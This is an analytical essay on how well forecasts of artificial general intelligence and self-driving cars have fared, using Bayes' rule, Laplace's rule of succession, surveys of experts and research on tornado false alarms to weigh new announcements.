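In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe stopped progress. He told TIME that his 2028 estimate was more than two decades old.

At the end of 2011, Shane Legg also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all learned rather than programmed. In 2022 DeepMind published Gato, which came close to this description. If Gato counts, it arrived more than two years later than he predicted.

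Legg now separates "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which can do everything people can, including inventing scientific theories and composing symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In November 2026 he raised his estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

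Whether Legg has kept to his date depends on what he meant in 2011 by "human level", a term he called rather vague at the time because a machine would surpass people at some things and fall short at others. If he meant a machine about as able as a typical person, he has kept the date and become more confident in it, but if he meant the whole range of human ability, he has moved it back by several years.

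### Elon Musk's one-year horizons

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, gave a date for self-driving cars every year from 2013 to 2025. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In February 2019 he said that full self-driving would be ready that year and added, "That is not a question mark." Two months later he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road within about fifteen months. In July 2023 he conceded, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time."

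Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car, and began removing the monitors in January 2026. By November 2026 it was running cars without monitors in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. Texas had registered 1,958 Teslas for driverless use by early December. So driverless Teslas arrived about six years after Musk's deadline, and in the thousands instead of a million. The software Tesla sells to car owners still requires a driver to supervise it.

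Tesla investors sued over Musk's statements about self-driving, alleging securities fraud. In September 2024 a judge dismissed the case, accepting that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. Some of them, such as the promise of a million robotaxis, look fairly specific to a layperson.

Some forecasts were more cautious. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would reach fifty US cities no earlier than 2028. When he reviewed his predictions in 2026, he saw no way for Waymo, Tesla's main competitor, to expand its service fivefold in 2027 after doubling it that year.

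In March 2024, Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029, according to the Inquirer's *Elon Musk* (2024). In an April interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" (Morris, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, 2024). Asked about AGI, which he defined as smarter than the smartest human, he said "probably next year, within two years", which meant April 2026 at the latest (BusinessLIVE, *Musk predicts AI will overtake smartest humans in 2025*, 2024).

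AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the end-of-2025 forecast as missed. The later deadline has passed too, though AI arguably already surpasses people in some of the hardest intellectual work. In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, but human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). That month Legg, who has strong reasons to announce AGI early, said it was still in the future.

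Musk may still prove closer than most experts. If AGI arrives in 2028, his forecast will have been off by two or three years, while the 2023 survey's median forecast of 2047 will have been off by 19 years.

### What the heads of AI companies have said

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tends to make predictions that are hard to check. In September 2025 he said that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" (Fortune, 2025). Taken literally, that may already have happened, since nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. He also said that OpenAI's newest model was already smarter than he was. By June 2026 he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That prediction is easier to test, but it is still unclear which kinds of intelligence count.

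Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI, could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Any arrival date after 2025 would be consistent with this forecast.

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When pressed, he said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly, everywhere". *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (2025), an essay addressed to effective altruists, calls this obfuscation. The criticism is fair, because Amodei's prediction was about code in general, but he defended it by citing only Anthropic and companies it worked with.

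Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer". He defines AGI more strictly than most of his rivals do, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity.

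In November 2026 Musk admitted that his company's then unreleased Grok 4.8 model was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months (*Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, International Business Times UK, November 2026). The prediction is about a product, so a missed deadline would not be evidence that AGI is far away.

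### What has expired

The first table lists forecasts of AGI or of something beyond it, with their outcomes as of early December 2026.

| Speaker | Date of statement | What was promised | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | April 2024 | AGI, meaning smarter than the smartest human | April 2026 | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2023, with surprise if after 2030 | First date missed, second not yet due |
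| Kurzweil | 1999, repeated 2005 | AGI | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Moravec | 2009 | Robots more intelligent than people | Well before 2050 | Not yet due |
| Legg | 2011 | Human-level AI | 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Not yet due |
| Hinton | 2023 | AGI | 2028 to 2043 | Not yet due |
| Musk | March 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Altman | June 2026 | AI that surpasses human intelligence | 2030 | Not yet due |
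| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Not yet due |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | Not yet due |
| Amodei | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" | Perhaps 2026, perhaps much later | Too vague to judge |
| Altman | September 2025 | Models that do things people can't | 2030 | Too vague to judge, perhaps already met |

The second covers products, hardware and narrower abilities.

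| Speaker | Date of statement | What was promised | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Late 1990s | Self-driving cars | 2009 | Missed |
| Musk | October 2016 | A Tesla that drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Hinton | 2016 | AI that makes radiologists obsolete | 2021 | Missed |
| Musk | April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |
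| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed, though he says it was true at Anthropic |
| Moravec | 1998 | A $1,000 computer with a brain's processing power | 2020s | Roughly on schedule |
| Musk | November 2026 | Grok 5 better than Claude Opus 5.5 | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman | January 2025 | AI agents that join the workforce | 2025 | Too vague to judge |

Since 2000, eight people in the first table have given a date or range for AGI or something like it, counting Kurzweil's 2005 book. Only Musk has had a deadline expire. A wider search would probably find more expired dates among less famous enthusiasts. Still, the claim that AGI forecasts keep failing rests mostly on evidence from before 1973, on Musk, or on promises about products.

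The other seven haven't been proved right either. Sarma and colleagues point out that too few forecasts in the field have resolved to check calibration, or whether events that forecasters call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Several of the best-known dates fall between 2028 and 2030, so the first table could change a lot in four years.

Kurzweil has kept the same date for 27 years, Hassabis has moved his closer, and Moravec moved his later, although the hardware was arriving about when he had first said it would. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023, 2024 and 2025 that AGI was five to twenty years away. He said so with low confidence, so it may be too literal to say that his date slipped by two years. The essay on the AI bubble complains that the forecasters behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, had pushed their date back to 2029 by late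 2025, and that the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from 2030 to 2033 within the year.

A good forecaster should move a date in response to evidence, as the essay grants. It objects to Musk pushing self-driving back by a year, every year, without asking whether his reasoning was wrong. The complaint about AI 2027 looks weaker a year later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, an event the scenario places two years ahead would take about two and a quarter to three years.

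### Lists of failures leave out the rest

Several websites that collect bad AI forecasts give a distorted picture. Boys Who Cried AI counts Legg's forecast as a failure because 2018 passed without human-level AI, though Legg had put the chance of it arriving by then at only 10%. It also declares Vinge wrong as of 2023, though he had said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived after 2030.

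Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* includes only claims whose deadlines have passed and that somebody has judged false, with one claim per person. All 29 entries are therefore failures, so the list can't show how often forecasters fail. One entry is the *Life* magazine quotation that Minsky disowned.

AI Forecast Ledger is fairer because it also tracks successes and open forecasts, but it picks the "loudest" predictions. By September 2026, five of its eleven forecasts had been resolved. The one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading school mathematics contest. Of the four that failed, only Musk's was about general intelligence.

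Admirers also cite a forecaster's record selectively. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* credits Kurzweil with predicting self-driving cars decades before they existed, although by his own account he got their date wrong.

The lists also miss most of the errors made by people who expected too little, because sceptics who say AGI is far away rarely set a near deadline that can be recorded as missed. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few to predict such progress in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Keenable's timeline includes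 Schmidt only for a different claim, that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year.

The December 2025 essay on the AI bubble argued that generative AI could do little of practical or financial value for businesses. By July 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was running at $100 billion a year.

Todd compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only company leaders were generally too optimistic. He suggests that someone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

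Todd isn't a neutral judge, because in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many people accused him of falling for company hype. He does report his own errors, including giving a 7% chance that AI would solve such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. Most of his comparisons are of benchmark scores and revenue, which don't directly test anyone's date for AGI. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

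## What a record of failed forecasts says about a new one

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI, AI far more capable than people, may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop. A listener who knows that the dates Simon, Good and Minsky gave all passed without their forecasts coming true has to decide how much weight to give such a claim, and can do much of that with simple arithmetic.

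### What an announcement is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. A listener needs three numbers: the probability that AGI was near before anyone announced it (the prior), the chance that experts would announce it if it were near, and the chance that they would announce it if it weren't. If N stands for "AGI is near" and A for "experts announce it", the rule is:

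P(N given A) = P(A given N) × P(N) ÷ [P(A given N) × P(N) + P(A given not N) × P(not N)]

Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near, and that experts would announce it 90% of the time if it were near and 30% of the time if it weren't. In 1,000 such cases, AGI would be near in 100, and experts would announce it in 90 of those. They would also announce it in 270 of the other 900. AGI would therefore be near in 90 of the 360 cases with an announcement, so the listener should raise their estimate from 10% to 25% after hearing one. An announcement is evidence that AGI is near even though three out of four are false alarms.

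Suppose experts are so enthusiastic that they would announce that AGI is near 90% of the time, whether or not it is. They would announce it in 90 of the 100 worlds where it is near and 810 of the 900 where it isn't. AGI is near in 90 of those 900 worlds, or 10%, which is the same probability as before the announcement.

A poor record of forecasts can justify ignoring a new announcement that AGI is near, but it can't lower the probability below what one thought it was before the announcement. The announcement should make AGI seem less likely only if experts make such announcements more often when AGI is far away than when it is near. That could happen if, for example, a company talked up AGI only when its products had stalled and it needed new investors. A list of missed dates is no evidence that this happens. "They always say that" is a good reason to return to one's earlier estimate, but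 it doesn't show what that estimate should have been.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the announcement if AGI is near divided by the chance of it if AGI isn't near. It is 3 in the first example and 1 in the second. Past failures help estimate only the denominator, because they show how often experts announce that AGI is near when it isn't. Unless AGI is near now, nobody has yet seen how often experts announce it when it is.

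The ratio also depends on who is speaking. Musk gave a new date for self-driving cars nearly every year for more than a decade, so his rate of false announcements must be close to 100%, and another "next year" from him should hardly change anyone's mind. A researcher who has called AGI remote for twenty years and now calls it near has a much lower rate. Additional speakers add evidence only if they reached their views separately. Two independent announcements with a ratio of 3 each would raise a listener's belief from 10% to 50%. If the second speaker is repeating the first, it should rise only to 25%, as it would after one announcement.

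### Seventy years without AGI

The 10% prior in this example is invented. A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives an estimate based on the record alone. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it happens on the next trial is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). The rule follows from Bayes' rule if we assume at the start that every success rate, from never to always, is equally likely.

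If each year since the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 counts as a trial, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of AGI in the next year at 1/72, or about 1.4%, after seventy years without success. The chance within the next *m* years is *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1), where *n* is the number of years without success. This is 10/81, or about 12%, for the next ten years, and it reaches 50% after 71 years, in 2097. So a person who knew only that people had been trying and failing for seventy years should still give AGI about a one in eight chance of arriving in the next decade, a good deal more than "it's all hype" suggests.

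This calculation doesn't use the failed forecasts. Seventy years without AGI would count the same if Simon and Minsky had never published theirs.

In 1956 the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which is more optimistic than anything Simon said. Seventy failures have removed most of that initial optimism, and it now makes little difference whether one counts in years or decades, but the starting date matters a lot. Someone who thinks the early programs were never steps toward AGI might start the count around 2010, when deep learning, the method behind today's systems, began to succeed. With only sixteen failures, the rule gives AGI a 5.6% chance of arriving in the next year and a 37% chance in the next ten.

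Counting years also gives 1975 and 2025 equal weight, though far more people and money went into AI in 2025. If the total effort ever spent on AI had been doubling every five years, the coming year would add about 15% to it, and applying the same reasoning to effort instead of years would give a 13% chance of AGI in that year.

No version of the calculation uses any information about present AI systems. The answer for next year would still be 1.4% if the best AI in the world were R1, a program that fitted circuit modules into cabinets for Digital, and it would also be about 1.4% on the day before AGI arrived.

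The Riemann hypothesis shows how much this can matter. At the end of 2025 it had been open for 166 years, so Laplace's rule put the chance of a proof in the following year at 0.6%. The proof came in November 2026. One unlikely event doesn't refute the rule, but people who looked at what AI could do in mathematics had already expected much faster progress than it implied. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a survey published a year before the proof, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and even that forecast now looks too slow.

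### When a doubtful claim is worth acting on

Someone who doubts a claim may still have reason to prepare in case it is true. Meteorologists have a rule that a precaution is worthwhile when the probability of the event is greater than *C* ÷ *L*, where *C* is the cost of the precaution and *L* is the loss it would prevent. Taking the precaution costs *C* for certain, while going without it costs *L* multiplied by the probability of the event, on average.

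If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of damage, it is worth buying when the chance of that damage is above 2%. A listener who already puts the chance at 10% should pay for it, even after giving the experts' announcement no weight. An announcement that raises the probability to 25% changes the decision only for precautions that cost between 10% and 25% of the loss they prevent, because cheaper ones were already worth buying and more expensive ones still aren't. At a 2% threshold, somebody can be right to act even if the damage fails to occur 49 times out of 50. For the same reason, a weather service can be right to issue tornado warnings even when most of them aren't followed by a tornado.

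People who discount every claim that AGI is near have reason to carry on as before only if they also think AGI is very unlikely, or that preparing for it is expensive or useless.

The rule has limits. *L* is only the loss that the precaution would avoid, so if nothing would help, no probability is high enough to justify the precaution. Some costs also recur, and a person who had spent 2% of the possible loss every year since 1956 would by now have spent 140% of it. Finally, if the loss is enormous, even a minute probability seems to justify almost any expense, which many people find absurd, though this problem doesn't arise at a probability of 10%.

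80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a career advice group, compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode. Nobody would board it just because the experts disagree. The comparison rightly shows that disagreement doesn't justify ignoring a risk, but staying off an aeroplane is a much smaller sacrifice than some proposed responses to AGI, such as halting its development. Sarma and colleagues deal with this better by matching precautions to the evidence each one needs. Governments can adjust their policies on jobs after they see workers losing them, while safety measures should be based on what the systems can do. They also suggest naming in advance the events that would make planners reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI doing more than half of AI research.

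### How well forecasters of AI have done

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to measure how well people predict when AGI will arrive. Researchers at Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, had collected 257 predictions about AI published since 1950, 95 of which implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If forecasters gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year for a 50% chance, he used that year. Sixty-two of these predictions came from people with relevant expertise and 33 from journalists, writers and amateurs.

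Expert predictions commonly differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 others. Fifteen predictions had already failed. Most of these dated from before the AI winters, and they placed AI about as far ahead as the other predictions did. One popular explanation for the clustering is that predicting AI in about twenty years makes a researcher's work sound important without much risk of being proved wrong in mid-career. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, a joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

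They had expected poor results, because research on expertise has found that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. People who forecast AGI get no such feedback. They also distinguished "grind" from "insight". People are fairly good at predicting when a large amount of familiar work, such as developing a video game, will be finished, but poor at predicting when someone will have a new idea, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People who forecast AGI from the falling price of computing treat it as grind, and few of them had shown that no new ideas were needed.

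The paper's practical advice was to dramatically widen the uncertainty around any forecast. People often cite the study as a reason to expect AGI late, but a wider range extends to earlier dates as well as later ones. Someone who was sure in 2012 that AGI would arrive after 2060 should have become less sure.

The failed forecasts' resemblance to the rest is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a correct forecast made twenty years before AGI arrived would appear in the same part of the graph as a wrong one from 1960 that also put AGI twenty years away.

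Muehlhauser objected that the forecasts came from too narrow a group. Of the 65 individual forecasts in a later version of the collection, he attributed 5 to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, 23 to people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, and 29 to others. The 29 is probably a slip for 19, because his counts add up to 75, and he wrote that the three named groups made up about 70% of the total, which matches 46 out of 65.

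Much of the sample came from one social circle. The people who collected the forecasts worked with an institute whose co-founder, Yudkowsky, was one of the 1990s futurists, and a website the institute had created published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser thought that collectors with contacts in machine learning might have found a quite different set of forecasts, and he came across several that the sample had missed. His objection weakens the finding that experts do no better than amateurs, but not the argument about feedback, which would apply to machine-learning researchers too.

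### Why the old mistakes could be happening again

A sceptic can accept all the arithmetic and still think that today's forecasters deserve less trust than it implies. If whatever misled Simon and Minsky is misleading people now, then impressive new results are the same kind of evidence that has always impressed people and has never led to AGI.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the best account of why past AI forecasts may have failed. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she attributes the failures to four mistaken assumptions. One is that success at a narrow task is a step on a continuous path to general intelligence. Bar-Hillel named this the first-step fallacy, and Hubert Dreyfus adopted the term. People described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as such steps.

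Another mistake is to assume that tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines. The reverse is often true (Moravec's paradox) because evolution has had a very long time to perfect seeing and walking, and people don't notice how much work these take. DeepMind's researchers called the board game Go one of "the most challenging of domains", and Marcus replied that charades would be harder for a machine.

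Mitchell takes a third mistake from Drew McDermott, who in 1976 mocked programmers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested naming such a part G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it understood. Test-makers do something similar when they call a set of questions a test of reading comprehension. Programs beat the human score and newspapers report that computers read better than people, but the programs turn out to have found statistical shortcuts to the answers. Finally, Mitchell doubts that intelligence is all in the brain. If human thought depends on having a body and emotions, a computer with as much processing power as a brain may still lack most of what matters, and Moravec's calculations about the retina are irrelevant.

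Careful people can make these errors too. Muehlhauser thought Shannon was sensible about the pace of progress, but Mitchell quotes Shannon saying in 1961 that he confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who made the cautious forecasts about driverless taxis, drew up a similar list of seven errors and marked four of them as affecting forecasts of AGI itself (Brooks 2017). People overestimate technologies in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. They use words such as "learn" and "understand", which cover many different abilities in people, for a small part of one ability in a machine. They also assume that a machine that performs a task well has the broader competence a person would have. A person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say whether one can eat a Frisbee,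 or whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the caption but answer neither question.

Brooks thought trust in exponential growth was the error that most damaged forecasts of runaway progress. Between 2003 and 2007, the storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256, because customers stopped asking for more once a device could hold anyone's whole music collection. Brooks saw deep learning as an isolated event that had taken thirty years to prepare, and he knew of no law for predicting when the next one would come.

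Sceptics can also build a low forecast without mentioning the record. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten things that would all have to happen before AI could do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour. It gives a 60% chance to the invention of the right algorithms, 16% to running costs falling far enough, 60% to cheap and capable robots, and 70% to avoiding derailment by war. The product of all ten is 0.4%. Sanders worked at OpenAI, so this forecast didn't come only from outside the field. He and Allyn-Feuer concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they defend their own choices. In 2023, Laplace's rule, applied only to the record of past failures, would have put AGI by 2043 at about 23%. Their target was more demanding than most definitions of AGI, but they still needed detailed claims about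 chips, robots and politics to get from 23% to below 1%.

### What the record leaves out

Until a one-time event happens, every forecast of it whose date has passed has failed. This was true of forecasts of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis until last month. It is also true of perpetual motion, which will never arrive, so the failures are not evidence that AGI will. We would see an unbroken run of failures whether or not AGI will ever arrive, so the run tells us only about timing, which Laplace's rule already takes into account.

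In 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander discussed a looser version of the cry-wolf argument on Astral Codex Ten. He kept meeting people who argued that AI would be safe because others had once feared coffee and coffee turned out to be safe. He compared this to arguing that AI is a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. For the argument to work, its users would have to show that baseless panics are more common than ignored dangers, such as tobacco or leaded petrol, and nobody has counted. An example is also almost no evidence if the speaker went looking for it, since there was bound to be one. Alexander found the same flaw in an argument from his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but this shows only that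 experts are sometimes wrong about what is impossible.

Alexander was writing about danger, and his criticism applies more to Mueller's comparison of AI with interwar chemical weapons than to the record of AGI forecasts. That record is reasonable to consult because the forecasts at least concern the same event, and several came from the people best placed to know. But his point about searching applies fully to the websites that collect only failures.

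The better reply to Mitchell and Brooks is that the evidence has changed in kind. In the 1960s a program that proved geometry theorems could do nothing else. Today one model can write software, discuss a photograph and work on mathematics, and it has passed several of the tests that sceptics set. In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student in the first month of a programming course. Any leading chatbot can now do that, and can answer his questions about the Frisbee. AI has also helped to prove the theorem that Armstrong and Sotala gave as an example of an insight whose date nobody could predict.

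The organisation METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, where length means the time a human expert would need. In April 2026, the best model managed tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), experts on the panel expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. It reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey had closed. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, two of whom had worked on the AI 2027 scenario, estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that task length doubles every four to four and a half months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours by about the end of 2026.

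That curve resembles Brooks's example of iPod storage, which stopped growing because customers did not want more. It is hard to imagine customers deciding that AI can now work for long enough. Brooks's warning that the process may not be exponential in the first place is harder to answer, and the curve covers only software tasks. Moravec's paradox has also held up well. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in a year when Tesla was still running driverless cars in only two states. The proof should be weaker evidence that AGI is near for someone whose definition includes plumbing than for someone who cares only about office work.

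Simon could also have said in 1957 that this time the evidence was different, because his programs were the first of their kind. But he couldn't have pointed to a recent run of forecasts that had come true early. Todd found that most groups other than company leaders have lately expected slower progress than occurred, so a listener who corrects for forecasters' errors should consider the direction of the latest errors.

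### Where the surveys have moved

AI researchers as a group do not habitually announce AGI, so a change in their views should count for more than another statement from a chief executive. Their dates have moved earlier, though less steadily than people often say. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2061. That date moved only to 2060 in the 2022 survey, then to 2047 in the 2023 survey. According to AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys, more than 1,700 researchers answered in 2023, and they also gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027. Their date for the full automation of labour was 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

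*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey first published as a book chapter in 2016, reports an older poll in which 35 participants at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence gave a median forecast of 2050. The group was small and self-selected, but its forecast was as early as that of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2026.

| Asked in | Who answered | Even chance by | Years ahead |
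|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| 2016 | AI researchers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Expert panel, if AGI comes before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |

The forecasts in the last two rows are 24 years ahead, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious. They may reflect a habit of saying "about twenty years". But that habit would also have led researchers to say about twenty years in 2016, and they said 45.

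The definitions differ from row to row, which limits the comparison. The 2026 panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AI could beat nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening by 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. That works out to roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These experts had watched the systems closely, but their estimates were only somewhat higher than the figures of about 15% and 25% from Laplace's rule, which just counts years.

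Other forecasters give much higher probabilities. In February 2026, the nearly 2,000 forecasts on Metaculus averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, where Laplace's rule gives about 4% and 9%. In January 2022, the site's median had been 2055. Sarma and colleagues find it reassuring that surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power have all moved in the same direction. That is somewhat reassuring, but all three followed the same few companies' product releases, and many of the forecasters read one another, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than three.

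Forecasters have also moved their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows most well-known forecasters bringing their dates closer in 2023 and 2024. During 2025 many of them, including Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community, moved their dates later again, which someone merely raising a false alarm would have no reason to do. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he had brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

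Short-range accuracy hasn't yet shown whether to trust forecasters who expect AGI soon or those who expect it later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted the events of 2025 about equally well, and the second group's small advantage could easily be chance. They mostly agreed about what the next models would be able to do, but disagreed about how much would remain to be done after that.

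## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

The second premise of the cry-wolf argument is that people judge new claims by the record of old ones. This is hard to test with AGI forecasts because so few have come due. Weather warnings provide a much better test because forecasters issue them often and everyone soon finds out whether the storm came. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of US tornado warnings were false alarms in the five years before the review. If false alarms simply taught people to ignore warnings, we would expect Americans in tornado-prone areas to have stopped heeding them long ago.

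Barnes writes in *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms* that few studies have documented false alarms making people ignore later warnings. Many people assume that they do, and Barnes cites newspaper headlines such as "The blizzard that wasn't" as signs of how common the assumption is.

### Fear of a shock that never came

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at Haifa University, ran the first long series of experiments on the question and published them in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told participants they would receive an intense electric shock at a set time, let them follow the time on a clock, and then cancelled the shock. When he threatened them again, he measured their heart rate and skin conductivity, which rises with sweating. They were less afraid the second time, and Breznitz called this drop in fear the false alarm effect.

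The drop was larger when the first threat had seemed more probable, and when the second threat resembled the first. If this holds outside the laboratory, a failed forecast of AGI reduces belief in later forecasts more when it was confident than when it was tentative, and it reduces belief in other AGI forecasts more than in warnings about, say, AI-assisted fraud. Breznitz also found that telling participants why he had cancelled the shock didn't restore the credibility of the threat.

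In some of the experiments, participants could protect themselves. Breznitz gave them three warnings over three minutes, and most of those who took protection did so as soon as the first one began. He suspected that the timing of this decision was the key to understanding how fear and action are related.

False alarms can make people slower to act on a warning that still frightens them. Breznitz could have missed this effect by mainly measuring fear. In Carnation, Washington, where the emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that the siren would still have set off a "rush of panic", but that she would then have waited to find out whether it was real. The false alarms had made her slower to leave, but a heart monitor would not have detected that.

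### What people do when the siren sounds

The economists Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado follows). Holding constant other factors, such as tornado strength and warning time, they expected 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. They estimated that earlier warnings and fewer false alarms had about equal effects on casualties, so the National Weather Service couldn't save lives by trading one for the other.

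This is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe people ignoring warnings. They inferred it from the casualties, and places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways their analysis did not account for.

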